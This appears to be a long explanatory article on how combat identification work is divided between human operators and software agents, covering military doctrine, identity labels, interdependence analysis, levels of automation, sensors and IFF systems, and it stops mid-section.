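# Dividing combat identification between human operators and software agents

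## What combat identification is and what work it involves

Combat identification (CID) means determining what a detected object is, and above all whose side it is on, well enough for someone to decide whether to fire on it. The object may be an aircraft, a ship, a vehicle or a person on foot. For most of military history, people did this by eye, helped by uniforms, flags and painted markings. Radar and guided missiles then extended combat far beyond the distance at which people can tell aircraft apart by eye. At those ranges, forces rely on radio queries, radar signatures, intercepted transmissions, flight plans and reports from other units.

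Software now handles part of that material. An *agent*, in this field, is any software that performs some of the identification work, from a classifier attached to a single sensor to a system that recommends an identity to an operator. The Defense Science Board (1996), a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, observed that people had traditionally combined the sources and made the firing decision in their heads. It judged that the load was already becoming excessive as sources multiplied, and urged the department to pursue automated procedures. Deciding which parts of the work to hand over requires knowing what the parts are.

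### What the military terms mean

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), define combat identification as the process of attaining "an accurate characterization of detected objects" that is "sufficient to support an engagement decision". They reissued the publication in April 2023, and the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* records only one change to the definition, from "attaining" to "achieving".

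The definition requires a characterisation good enough for the decision at hand, with no fixed standard of certainty. The commander weighs confidence in the identification against the consequences of a mistake. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that during a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles, a commander may have to accept weaker evidence and a higher risk of hitting friendly forces so that no attacker gets through.

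Doctrine ties combat identification to one decision, but researchers sometimes define it more broadly. Bryant and Smith (2009), in the Canadian defence research report *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, treat it as a capability that also includes managing the battlespace and making the best use of weapons and forces.

*Positive identification* means identification from evidence about the object itself, such as a visual sighting, a coded reply, a radar signature or a known point of origin. Friends as well as enemies can be positively identified, for example by a coded reply. The alternative is *procedural identification*, which relies on whether an aircraft keeps to the agreed routes, heights and times. Operators assume an aircraft is friendly while it follows these rules, and may assume it is hostile if it breaks them and nobody has positively identified it.

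*Rules of engagement* are a military authority's directives on when, and within what limits, its forces may start or continue fighting. They affect identification because they also specify what a crew should presume when it lacks enough evidence to make an identification.

### One contact, from detection to decision

Suppose friendly fighters are guarding a stretch of airspace when an aircraft approaches. They send an identification query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but receive no answer. One report suggests that the aircraft is of a type the enemy flies, while another suggests that it is a friendly aircraft returning from a mission.

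When radar first detects an aircraft, the aircraft is only a *contact*. The system then links successive detections into one record, called a *track*, with a position, course, speed and height. Every later judgement about identity is attached to the track, which is a weak point because the radar may lose the aircraft if it flies behind a mountain or close alongside another. An operator who then sees a new return cannot be sure that the old identity still belongs to it.

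Four jobs lie between the first detection and a usable identity.

*Sensing* means collecting raw observations of where the aircraft is, how it moves, what it transmits and how it reflects radar. Some observations come from the fighters' own equipment, and others from ships, ground stations or radar aircraft.

The *friendly-status check* is the search for evidence that the contact belongs to one's own or allied forces. The standard tool is the query, but as the Defense Science Board put it, a question-and-answer system can only divide contacts into those that reply as friends and those that do not reply. The second group includes enemies, airliners and friends with broken transponders. The silence in the example therefore removes one reason to think the aircraft is friendly but gives no reason to think it is hostile.

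The *enemy-status check* is the search for that missing reason. *Who Goes There* (1993), a study of friendly fire by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, describes a natural order for the two checks. Cooperative methods such as the query first sort contacts into friends and unknowns, then methods that need no help from the target look for foes among the unknowns. Aircraft type is one such clue, but it is weaker than it was during the Cold War, when the two blocs flew different aircraft. In the 1991 Gulf War, according to the study's chapter *Avoiding Fratricide*, Iraq flew some of the same French-made aircraft as France, which was fighting on the American side, and Syria, another coalition member, used the same Soviet tanks as Iraq. A report that correctly identifies an "enemy type" may therefore still be wrong about which side the contact is on.

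*Correlation* is the job of deciding which reports concern the same object and combining them into one identity estimate. The two reports in the example may describe different aircraft, in which case they do not conflict and the operator has to work out which aircraft is approaching. If they describe the same aircraft, somebody has to weigh them against each other and against the lack of a reply. Most of the evidence would fit either a friendly aircraft with a damaged transponder or an enemy that has followed a returning formation home. Planners have to allow for both. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for procedures to recover aircraft that cannot identify themselves, and for areas in which to separate returning strike aircraft from any enemies among them.

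US air-to-air rules in the Gulf War treated the jobs as separate tests. According to the Defense Science Board, a pilot needed three things before firing: no friendly reply, a positive indication that the target was hostile, and support from a source outside the aircraft, such as an airborne radar plane. The F-18 fighter lacked the equipment to meet these conditions, so it could not take part in the air-to-air battle. The approaching aircraft in the example would meet the first condition, and the type report might meet the second. The report that a friendly aircraft was returning, if it came from an outside source, would prevent the third from being met.

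Once an estimate exists, someone makes a *declaration*, the formal assignment of an identity to the track. The decision to engage is a separate, later step, because doctrine distinguishes the authority to identify from the authority to fire. A target can be declared "hostile" and still not be fired on, for instance because it is out of range.

Designers of human-machine teams need the work broken down at least this finely because they rate each person and agent on every task. The four-level scale runs from being able to do the whole task alone to being unable to do it.

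### The identity labels

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe an "ID matrix", a logic tree that sorts a track into a category such as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown and follows it as long as it stays in the area. NATO's standard identities are more detailed and include labels for probable cases.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has evaluated the track yet |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated the track, and the evidence does not support an identity |
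| Friend | The track belongs to one's own or allied forces |
| Assumed friend | Behaviour, characteristics or origin make the track a probable friend |
| Neutral | The track neither supports nor opposes friendly forces |
| Suspect | Behaviour, characteristics, origin or nationality make the track a possible enemy |
| Hostile | The track belongs to an opposing force or behaves as a threat |

Exercises add two more, "joker" and "faker", for friendly units playing suspects and hostiles. The consequences of each label vary. The joint force commander approves the criteria for each classification and its meaning as part of the air defence plan, and can change both, including what "hostile" permits, as the operation changes.

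Unlike "pending", "unknown" is a result, which means that somebody has done the checks and found that they do not settle the matter. The Defense Science Board likewise put "don't know" alongside friendly, hostile and neutral in its chart of what the declaration process can produce. For the aircraft in the example, "unknown" is a defensible declaration on the evidence so far, and it signals to the patrol that another source or a closer look is worth having if time allows. Software needs the same option. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, a paper on automated estimates, argues that an automated method must convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to its user. An agent that can output only "friend" or "hostile" would have to guess in unclear cases, without showing the user any of these.

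How a crew treats an unknown depends on what it is defending. *Avoiding Fratricide* explains that Navy fighters protecting an aircraft carrier during hostilities treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or at least no threat, because one attacker that gets through can cripple the ship. Fighters that defend a wide area with several layers of defence behind them make the opposite presumption, since an intruder they miss will meet the next layer. Carrier fighters could therefore fire on a silent aircraft that the wide-area fighters would escort, even if both had the same two reports about it.

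### Where the jobs sit in the decision loop

Military writers often describe decisions under time pressure with the observe-orient-decide-act loop, which the US Air Force officer John Boyd devised. The decision-maker takes in information, makes sense of it, chooses what to do and does it, which changes the situation and starts the loop again.

Sensing is observing. The friendly-status check, the enemy-status check and correlation are parts of orienting, and declaration is deciding. Acting is whatever follows from the label, which could be firing, if someone with the authority orders it, holding fire, or sending a fighter close enough to look. In the example, sending a fighter would produce a new observation, and the patrol would repeat the loop with better evidence but less time.

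Boyd's loop fits imperfectly in one respect, because it has a single deciding step, while identification leads to two decisions, what to call the track and whether to fire on it. Treating them as one makes it easy to overlook that a machine might help with the first and have no part in the second. The mapping is still useful because it shows that three of the four jobs are part of orienting. A better radar improves observing, so it can leave the operator with more to reconcile and no more time to do it.

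### Three ways to get it wrong

Identification can fail in three ways that matter for the division of work. A force can fire on a friend, which the military calls fratricide. It can fire on a civilian or a neutral, which Bryant and Smith call "neutricide". Or it can fail to recognise an enemy and let the attack through. *Avoiding Fratricide* groups the first two as friends or neutrals mistaken for enemies, but the remedies differ. For example, a better transponder protects a friend who carries one but does little for an airliner that has no access to the military codes.

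In 1994, US forces policing a no-fly zone over Iraq shot down American Black Hawk helicopters. In 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Failures to fire on an enemy are harder to document, because nobody has to account for not firing. Some critics alleged that strict identification requirements let an Iraqi fighter escape early in the Gulf War and that it later shot down a US Navy jet. The Pentagon was uncertain but thought a surface-to-air missile had more likely hit the jet.

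Some weapon systems, including Patriot missile batteries and ships with the Aegis combat system, can assign identities automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say this reduces workload and speeds up identification when the sky is crowded, but warn that it can also lead to friendly fire, engagement of civilians and "inadvertent protection for the enemy".

A force cannot eliminate all three errors by being careful. A force that never fires kills no friends but suffers heavily from the enemy, while one that fires at everything kills many friends but suffers little from the enemy. The Defense Science Board plotted total casualties as a curve with its lowest point between those extremes, and concluded that minimizing total casualties usually does not minimize casualties from friendly fire. Better identification lowers the whole curve because it lets a force fight more aggressively at the same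 risk to its own side.

Friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 US combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24 per cent, and this figure gave combat identification its modern prominence. Military writers had long assumed a share of about 2 per cent. The Office of Technology Assessment found that assumption unrealistic and suggested, from casualty surveys of the Second World War and Vietnam, that 15 to 20 per cent may be normal. The Gulf share also looked high because total US losses were so low, and because US tank shells left traces of depleted uranium that made mistakes undeniable.

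All the American victims of friendly fire in that war were on the ground, so the figure is of little use for judging cases like the approaching aircraft. The absence of victims in the air does not prove that aircraft identification worked, because Iraq mounted no serious air threat and US ground and naval air defences could hold their fire. When the services tested fighters and missile batteries in shared airspace in the early 1990s, simulated friendly-fire rates passed 30 per cent in some trials, though the Defense Science Board thought the numbers too high to take literally and blamed lack of practice with a complex procedure.

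Misidentification is only one of several causes of friendly fire. In a US Army breakdown of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment, it accounted for 26 per cent. Poor coordination, which left units where their neighbours did not expect them, accounted for 45 per cent, and even a perfect identification device would not have corrected their positions.

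## How the four assistance levels are defined

Interdependence analysis is a design method for deciding how people and machines should share a job. The designer breaks the job into tasks, rates how well each team member could perform each task, and rates how much the other members could help. Each rating has four levels, which apply equally to people and software.

The method comes from robotics. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues published an early table of what a person and a computer need from each other during a shared decision in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), and a full procedure with colour-coded ratings in *Coactive Design* (2014). They call the wider approach "coactive design": engineers plan a machine's abilities around how it and its human partners will rely on each other.

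The performer's rating measures *capacity*, which Johnson and colleagues define as everything a team member needs to do an activity competently alone: knowledge, skills, abilities, and resources such as time and energy. A robot with the knowledge to fetch a can of soda still lacks the capacity if its battery will not last the trip. Similarly, a radar classifier that needs thirty seconds of clean signal lacks the capacity to identify an aircraft that will be within missile range in twenty.

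A member who lacks capacity has a *hard* dependency, so the activity cannot go ahead without help. A member who could manage alone but would do better with help has a *soft* dependency. For example, a fighter crew can work without knowing that a friendly formation is running late, but they will judge the next silent contact better if a radar operator tells them. Johnson's group suspects that how teams handle soft dependencies often separates great teams from good ones, but this is an impression from their own observations, and they give no measurements.

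### Building the table

The 2014 paper's main worked example is a 2013 robotics contest in which the US defence research agency DARPA had teams control a simulated humanoid robot over a network with a delay of at least half a second. One of the three tasks was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. Johnson and colleagues competed as part of a team from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida and built an interdependence table for picking up the hose.

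The designer begins with an ordinary task analysis, which divides the job into subtasks such as walking up to the hose, positioning the hand and verifying the grasp. The designer then lists the capacities each subtask needs, meaning whatever someone has to know, sense, recognise, decide or do. A subtask can need several capacities; verifying a grasp, for instance, requires knowing where the hand is and where the hose is.

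The designer then names a *performer*, the member who would carry out the task, and lists the other members as *supporters*. This assignment is one alternative and has its own set of columns. For the next alternative, the designer makes another member the performer and fills in a new set. The hose team had two alternatives, one with the robot as performer and the operator as supporter, and one with the roles reversed.

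Next the designer rates the performer and each supporter on every row, and uses the pattern of ratings to choose which arrangements to build. On the hose task, the operator could do little to help the robot balance, because any correction would arrive half a second late. The team therefore worked hard on a walking algorithm that could work alone. The operator could easily recognise the hose and the robot could not, so the team left recognition to the operator. Both could position the hand, but not reliably, so the team kept both options, and the operator could try if the robot missed.

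### The two columns of the scale

The wording in the table below follows *Viewing Air Battle Management Through the Lens of Interdependence* (Peterson, McGuirl and colleagues, 2021), which adapted the scale for officers directing military aircraft. The colours match those in the 2014 paper.

| Level | Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green | Can do it all | Assistance could improve efficiency |
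| 2 | Yellow | Can do it all, but with reliability below 100% | Assistance could improve reliability |
| 3 | Orange | Can contribute but needs assistance | Assistance is required |
| 4 | Red | Cannot do it | Cannot provide assistance |

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the performer's levels with simple robots. A robot that can find its way around an office unaided is green. One that usually, but not always, recognises a coffee mug is yellow. One that can lift 50 pounds is orange for heavier loads, since it can take part of the weight. One that cannot open a door is red for that task.

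For supporters, a person who helps the robot recognise mugs is rated yellow, and one who takes the rest of a heavy load is rated orange. A robot can also support a person, and one that finds the shortest route faster than its human partner is rated green.

A supporter's colour shows what their help would add for the performer, not how skilled the supporter is. Green is the best rating a performer can have, but for a supporter it means only that the help would save time or effort. The same expert would be rated green when supporting a performer who can manage alone and orange when supporting one who cannot. The designer therefore has to redo the supporter's rating whenever the performer changes.

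### Reading a pair of ratings

The designer reads the performer's and supporter's ratings together, because a single rating is little help in judging whether an arrangement will work. Johnson and colleagues recommend looking for team members who lack a capacity that someone else can supply, unreliable members whom someone else can back up, and overlaps in capacity that might make the team faster or more robust.

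| Performer | Supporter | What the pair means |
|---|---|---|
| Can do it all | Cannot assist | The performer works alone |
| Can do it all | Could improve efficiency | Help is optional and saves time or effort |
| Reliability below 100% | Could improve reliability | Help is optional and reduces errors |
| Reliability below 100% | Cannot assist | The performer works alone, and its errors go uncorrected |
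| Needs assistance | Assistance is required | The task depends on the help |
| Needs assistance | Cannot assist | The arrangement is not viable |
| Cannot do it | Any rating | The designer must find another performer for this row |

Some pairs of ratings are contradictory. If the performer can do the whole task (green), the supporter's help can't be required (orange), so a pair with both ratings means that someone has made a mistake or rated two different tasks.

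Help is classed as "optional" if the task can proceed without it, even if going without it would be too risky. For example, an agent that identifies most aircraft correctly can run unassisted, so the method would class an operator who catches its remaining errors as optional. A commander may well still require the operator if one of those errors could bring down an airliner. The colours do not show such requirements, which depend on how much risk is acceptable.

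A red cell does not necessarily rule out the whole job. The hose-carrying robot could not recognise a hose, but the operator could drag a virtual hose into position in a three-dimensional model of the scene, and the robot could then plan its footsteps from the model. This made the operator the performer for recognition, while the robot remained the performer for walking.

### Observability, predictability and directability

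After the designer chooses which kinds of help to support, the team needs ways to give and receive that help. Johnson and colleagues group these needs into three categories.

*Observability* means that members make available to one another the relevant parts of their own status and of what they know about the team, the task and the surroundings. It also means that they can notice and interpret this information. *Predictability* means that a member's actions are regular enough for others to rely on when they plan their own. *Directability* means that members can influence one another's behaviour through orders, suggestions or warnings.

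Their small example is a robot from Terrence Fong's 2001 doctoral work. It could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether one was passable, and a person could help it decide. For this to work, the person has to see the obstacle (observability), the robot has to ask before driving on (predictability), and the answer has to change what the robot does next (directability). Fong met all three needs with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself. An identification agent that refers doubtful contacts to an operator has the same three needs, and its designer also has to decide what it does when the operator is too busy to reply.

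A designer needs enough of each property to support the chosen relationships, but too much, including too much information, can hurt as badly as too little. Every remedy also creates new needs. For example, a blind person who relies on a guide dog for navigation needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Likewise, an operator who backs up a classifier needs access to its evidence and time to look at it.

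The hose team first tried to automate the grasp without these properties, by recording a successful sequence of movements and playing it back. The robot could not verify its own grasp, and the playback gave the operator no chance to verify it either. After many failures, the team switched to step-by-step playback with a preview of each movement, which made the robot's actions observable and predictable. A bad step still meant abandoning the script and starting again, so the team added directability by letting the operator alter, repeat or skip steps.

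The team used about ten of these scripts in each of the contest's five hose runs, and half of the scripts ran without intervention. Eight of the fifty failed, and the team recovered from all eight failures. An older method, moving the arm joint by joint, accounted for only 1 per cent of arm commands, but the team would have failed three of the five runs without it. A designer who looked only at how often the operator used each control might have removed it.

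### A classifier that is right 97 per cent of the time

The boundary between "reliability below 100%" and "needs assistance" can be hard to draw in practice. Suppose a classifier names an aircraft's type from its radar signature. It is right 97 per cent of the time on the types in its library, but it cannot recognise any others.

The classifier's 3 per cent error rate on listed types is a reliability problem, because it can identify these types but sometimes gets them wrong. With unlisted types, it lacks the capacity to identify them at all, so repeated attempts won't help, just as they won't help the robot that can lift 50 pounds to lift 60.

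A single accuracy figure does not separate errors caused by the classifier's unreliability from those caused by gaps in its library. If 90 of the next 100 aircraft are of listed types, the classifier will name about 87 correctly. About three of its errors will come from unreliability and ten from gaps. If the enemy brings new aircraft and only 60 of the next 100 are of listed types, the same classifier will name about 58 correctly.

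The level of a classifier that recognizes only the aircraft types in its library depends on how the designer words the task. If the task is "name the type of a listed aircraft", the classifier is at level two, and help is optional. If the task is "name the type of any aircraft", it is at level three, because someone else has to handle the unlisted ones. A careful designer might add a row for "notice that an aircraft is not in the library". A classifier that always picks the closest listed type cannot do this task, so it is at level four there.

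The extra row matters because a classifier that can output "unknown" can request help with the contacts that need it, as Fong's robot did. Without that output, the operator would have to check every contact to find those few, which would remove most of the benefit of having the classifier.

The boundary can also move as engineers learn more. If they find that nearly all the errors on listed types occur when the radar is behind the aircraft, they can split the row into front and rear views. The classifier is close to perfect from the front but lacks the capacity to identify aircraft from the rear, so what looked like unreliability is a gap in capacity that the team can plan around. An error belongs under reliability only while nobody can predict which cases will go wrong.

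### The dispute over levels of automation

An older and better-known approach ranks systems by how much of a decision the machine takes over. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised the standard scale in 1978, in a study of remotely operated underwater robots. At level one the person does everything. At levels two to four the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level seven up it acts first, and the levels differ in what it reports to the person afterwards. At level ten it decides everything and ignores the person.

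In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens applied the levels separately to four types of function: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer can therefore set a different level for each function in one system. In identification, software might run the sensors almost unaided and do much of the work of comparing reports, but only suggest which identity to declare.

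An assistance level rates what a team member, human or machine, could do, whereas a level of automation describes how much the machine does. Johnson's group thinks the older levels-of-automation scale leaves out most of what a designer needs.

Many of the objections Johnson and colleagues raised in 2011 concern the ordering of the levels, which do not clearly rise from less machine control to more. Listing options ranks below choosing one, but if the person has no other way of knowing the options, whoever filters the list may have more control over the decision. An identification agent that offers an operator only "friend" and "neutral" has ruled out "hostile" before the operator begins, yet it ranks low on the ten-level scale.

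The same machine can also look fully autonomous or not autonomous at all, depending on whether autonomy means self-sufficiency or self-direction. A system at level six may do all the work itself but act only when a person starts it. The size of the task matters too, and almost any machine qualifies as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. For example, some of the driverless cars in a DARPA contest could follow a road but could not deal with traffic, so they were fully autonomous at following an empty road but only semi-autonomous at driving.

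Johnson and colleagues also point out that Sheridan and Verplank had a narrower purpose than their successors assumed. The original table covered "a single elemental decisive step", and Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Listing the functions one after another also makes it easy to forget what is happening in parallel. At level six, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", so the person must be monitoring the machine while it works. The table of functions includes neither this monitoring nor a way to stop the machine.

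Two of these criticisms also apply to interdependence analysis. The invented classifier's rating moved between levels two, three and four as the wording of its task changed, which is the task-size problem again. But the designer has to write the task down in the table, so another engineer can see what the rating refers to and dispute it. The four levels are also only loosely ordered, as the supporter's column shows.

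The argument continued in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, where David Kaber, an industrial engineer who had helped develop levels of automation, argued for improving them. He wrote that designers need detailed accounts of how people respond at each level, including their performance, workload and situation awareness, in both normal and abnormal conditions. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) later reviewed the contributions and matched the rival methods to different stages of a system's life. Levels of automation suit the concept stage, when a team is comparing rough divisions of work. Coactive design suits detailed design, testing and operation, because it requires a workflow plan and data on what each member can do.

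Other contributors were more critical. In Kaber's summary, Mica Endsley thought levels were useful as one part of a broader model, while Mary Cummings thought their only use in design was to classify systems. Neelam Naikar objected that levels record "who does what" when a designer needs to know "who can do what". The four-level scale is meant to record who can do what.

The critics also doubted that anyone would collect the data Kaber wanted. In their response to him, Jamieson and Skraaning welcomed his interest in teamwork and trust but recalled an old complaint that methods for dividing work between people and machines had relied on large amounts of human performance data, fitted to the specific conditions of a new design. This is a difficulty for coactive design too, because a designer who writes that an operator "could improve reliability" is predicting human performance and needs evidence.

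Defenders of the older approach can cite a meta-analysis that linked higher degrees of automation to better performance and lower workload when the automation works as intended, and to worse human performance when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Jamieson and Skraaning questioned in 2019 whether it holds in complex real-world settings. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that these critics had not properly tested it. If the effect holds, levels of automation have a predictive use that interdependence analysis has not claimed for its colours.

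The two approaches are mostly useful for different questions. Sheridan and Verplank's scale fits declaration fairly well, because choosing an identity for a track is close to a single decision. It fits the rest of identification badly, because sensing, checking and correlation run at the same time and use one another's results.

The Norwegian defence study *Exploring human-autonomy teaming methods in challenging environments* (Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker, 2024) compared the approaches for a hypothetical team of F-35 pilots and "loyal wingmen", uncrewed aircraft that fly ahead to find, jam or strike enemy air defences. It considered how complex the situation was, measured by the number of radars, launchers and command posts, and how quickly it changed as enemy fighters arrived. It also considered mixed initiative, in which the team member best placed at the moment takes over a subtask.

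When there are few threats and the situation changes little, a planner can decide beforehand who does what, and using levels of automation keeps communication to a minimum. As threats multiply, the tasks become harder to separate in advance and the team needs continual feedback, which favours mixed initiative and, even more, coactive design. Military officers in workshops broadly agreed with this analysis, but Stensrud and colleagues call the results preliminary and recommend experiments.

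A crowded sky is complex and changes quickly, which favours coactive design, but identification decisions may have to be made within seconds. Stensrud and colleagues warn that coactive design may at first be too reactive for time-critical tasks. They suggest using the approaches together, for example by fixing some allocations in advance so that the rest of the team's behaviour stays predictable.

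### How far designers can rely on the ratings

The ratings are expert judgements. A designer considers the task and the team and picks a colour, and two designers might pick different ones. The robotics contest provides little evidence of how accurate these judgements are. Johnson's team came first of 26 with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up, which suggests that the approach can produce a good system. But the teams also differed in skill and software, and nobody compared the colours with measured performance. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method. They make the more modest claim that it offers a repeatable procedure and a reasonable way to evaluate the results.

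The definitions set no numerical cut-offs between the levels. A classifier that is right 60 per cent of the time and one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time are both yellow, because both fall below 100 per cent reliability. Taken literally, the definitions would make hardly any person or machine green. In *Coactive Design in Systems Engineering*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis on search-and-rescue robots, Tai (2021) proposed that later work consider adding a required specification for each capacity, along with categories that do not depend on colour. With a specification, "name the type" might become "name the type correctly for at least 95 per cent of listed aircraft within ten seconds", which engineers could test.

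Even with a specification, somebody has to use judgement to choose the 95 per cent figure. An accuracy that is high enough for sending a fighter to look may be far too low for launching a missile, so the same classifier could reasonably be green for the first purpose and yellow for the second.

Ratings also go out of date. The table for the hose task recorded the ratings at one point in the project, after the engineers had built a basic video interface. Before that, the operator could not see the hose at all. Conditions can change just as much during a mission. For example, a supporter working over a radio link can no longer assist if the aircraft stops transmitting to avoid detection. To handle such changes, Peterson and colleagues built a table whose colours changed after each mission update to reflect the current state of each aircraft's weapons and sensors.

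Researchers at the Florida institute have since tried to build the analysis into running software. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022) introduces joint activity graphs, which describe each activity by its subtasks, inputs, outputs, the links that carry data between subtasks, and a *synthesis function* (the rule for combining the subtasks' results). The researchers deliberately left team membership out of the graph. A separate program tracks the members and determines who should take part in each activity as events unfold. The researchers demonstrated the software in games of capture the flag between teams of aerial and ground robots.

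The synthesis function fills a gap in the colour table, which rates each row separately and has no rule for combining the ratings. In the Gulf War, a pilot could fire only if all three identification tests succeeded, so one weak test could keep the pilot from firing. If any one test had been sufficient, a weak test would have mattered much less if another was strong. Two systems with identical colours could therefore perform very differently. The graphs still do not measure how good each member is at a task, so they handle changing conditions better than the lack of a numerical threshold.

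The scale also does not show who is authorised to decide. Johnson and colleagues recognise that rules permitting or forbidding an action create dependencies between team members, but they treat these separately from capacity, and the performer's colours rate only capacity. Stensrud and colleagues found a similar gap when they assigned levels of automation to the wingman's tasks, and added a separate entry for who was "in charge". They thought the wingman might collect sensor data at least as well as the F-35, and that releasing a weapon might be technically easier for it than advanced jamming. But they kept the pilot in charge of updating target data and of strikes, because the rules of engagement apply to those tasks. Likewise, an agent rated "can do it all" at assigning identities may have no authority to declare a target hostile, and the officer who has that authority may need help to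 read a radar signature.

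## Sensing and checking whether a contact is friendly or hostile

How much help that officer needs depends on what the sensors can measure and how much of it software can interpret. Sensing, the friendly-status check and the enemy-status check use different inputs and fail for different reasons, so an agent may rate well on one and poorly on another.

### Sensing

Sensors collect energy that an object reflects or gives off. Radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes, infrared cameras detect heat, and passive receivers detect signals from the object's own radios and radars. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces an image by combining the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects along its path. Because it uses radio waves, it works at night and through cloud.

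Each sensor involves compromises. The Office of Technology Assessment explains that longer waves pass more easily through smoke, dust and rain, but need a larger antenna or lens to produce an equally sharp image. A radar that detects a distant aircraft in bad weather may therefore show it only as a blob. Sensors that transmit usually have a longer range than passive ones, but transmitting can reveal their position.

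The software first has to determine whether anything is there. Every receiver picks up noise, and the ground, sea and weather produce echoes. The software compares the signal from each patch of sky or ground with a threshold and reports a contact if the signal is stronger.

Suppose a radar examines a million patches on every sweep. If noise exceeds the detection threshold in one patch in a million, each sweep produces about one false contact. Lowering the threshold reveals fainter aircraft, but if noise then exceeds it in one patch in ten thousand, each sweep produces about a hundred false contacts. Many detectors adjust the threshold to the local background to keep the false-alarm rate constant. Engineers plot the trade-off as a curve of real objects detected against false alarms. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve. Getting more detections for the same number of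 false alarms requires a better sensor, better processing or a longer look.

Sensing produces contacts, which the software links into tracks, and the measurements needed for later checks. An agent can do most of this alone, and nobody could inspect a million patches per sweep by eye. People decide how many false alarms a crew can tolerate, and they can sometimes recognise a false contact from its surroundings. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the example of a small blob in a thermal sight that could be an enemy tank or a large warm rock.

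Sensing fails when an object is faint, hidden or too close to another one. A missed object is usually worse for the rest of the system than a false contact, because later checks can still reject a false contact. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) separates detection, which locates possible targets in a large synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image, from classification, which identifies them. If the detector misses a vehicle, the classifier never processes it.

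### Checking for friends

Most friendly-status checks centre on *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a coded query and reply. IFF dates from the early days of radar, when operators could detect ships and aircraft they could not identify. In 1939, the US Navy fitted a destroyer with metal rods on a rotating pole, which made its radar echo grow and shrink in a recognisable rhythm. An enemy could easily have copied this, and later systems came to rely on codes.

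In a modern system, an *interrogator* mounted with the radar sends the query towards the contact, and the display shows the transponder's reply beside the track. Interrogators cost more than transponders because they have to be aimed, so some aircraft carry only a transponder and can reply to queries but not send them.

The queries come in several modes, some of which the military shares with civil air traffic control. In one shared mode, an aircraft replies with one of 4,096 identity numbers, and in another it reports its height. These replies help an operator recognise an airliner, but they are not secret and do not prove that an aircraft is friendly. Proving that requires an encrypted military mode, which airliners do not carry. The current American one is Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4. NAVAIR's *Navy marks friend, foe identification system milestone*, an announcement by the US Navy's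 aviation command, reports that the 10,000th transponder able to use Mode 5 had been produced, for installation on nearly every type of Navy, Army and Coast Guard platform.

The query produces either a valid reply or silence. A valid reply is strong evidence of a friend because an outsider should not be able to produce one. Silence may come from an enemy, an airliner, a friend with a broken transponder or without the current code, or an ally with different equipment. Asia Times reports that pilots also switch transponders off so that replies do not give away their position. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had done this in Vietnam as soon as they entered enemy airspace.

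Mode 5 partly addresses the last problem. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, describes a "lethal interrogation" that a crew sends just before releasing a weapon, as a final attempt to get a reply. It is designed to work even if the other aircraft's Mode 5 transponder is in standby. Mode 5 also delays each reply by a random interval so that replies from aircraft flying close together don't overlap, according to DOT&E's report from the year before, *Mark XIIA IFF*.

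IFF also depends on maintenance and training. In 1996, the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to put off major improvements to the existing system and focus on making sure the sets worked and operators knew how to use them. Some Army air defence units in Europe had complained that handling the secret codes was so burdensome that it stifled training.

In *position reporting*, friendly units work out their own positions, usually by satellite navigation, and send them over a data link. Software compares the reports with the tracks and marks any match as friendly. The check does not work when a report is late, the link fails, or a unit has no compatible radio, so a missing report, like a missing reply, does not show that a contact is hostile. Matching a report to the right track is also a correlation problem.

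Position reports and IFF can partly stand in for each other. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a computer simulation of land combat in which either perfect knowledge of everyone's position or perfect IFF eliminated friendly fire. Two programmes could therefore each prevent 75 per cent of friendly-fire incidents, because many of the incidents they prevented would be the same ones.

*Flight plans and safe corridors* supply the procedural evidence. The software checks each track against the day's plan and the airspace rules, and reports whether it complies. This works only if everyone has the same plan. During the 1991 Gulf War, the daily air tasking orders took a long time to send between the services because they were so long and Navy and Air Force radios were often incompatible. Aircraft also violated the Army's air defence areas many times. None of these violations ended in a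 Patriot missile battery shooting down a friendly aircraft, because the batteries had standing orders not to fire at aircraft. A crew that treated every aircraft outside its corridor as hostile could have shot down many friendly ones.

Software can send queries, match positions and check flight plans faster than an operator. But an operator can have information that was never entered into the system, such as a squadron's report of a failed transponder or news that a tanker is running late. The operator may also be able to ask the crew by radio.

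### What a reply or a silence is worth

Words such as "strong" and "weak" do not tell a designer how far a reading should change anyone's mind. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, a study for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, expresses the strength of evidence with a *sensor performance matrix*. The matrix lists every result a sensor can give and the probability of each result for each true identity. Ralston counts any source of identity information as a sensor, including a person looking out of a window. His example for IFF uses invented numbers:

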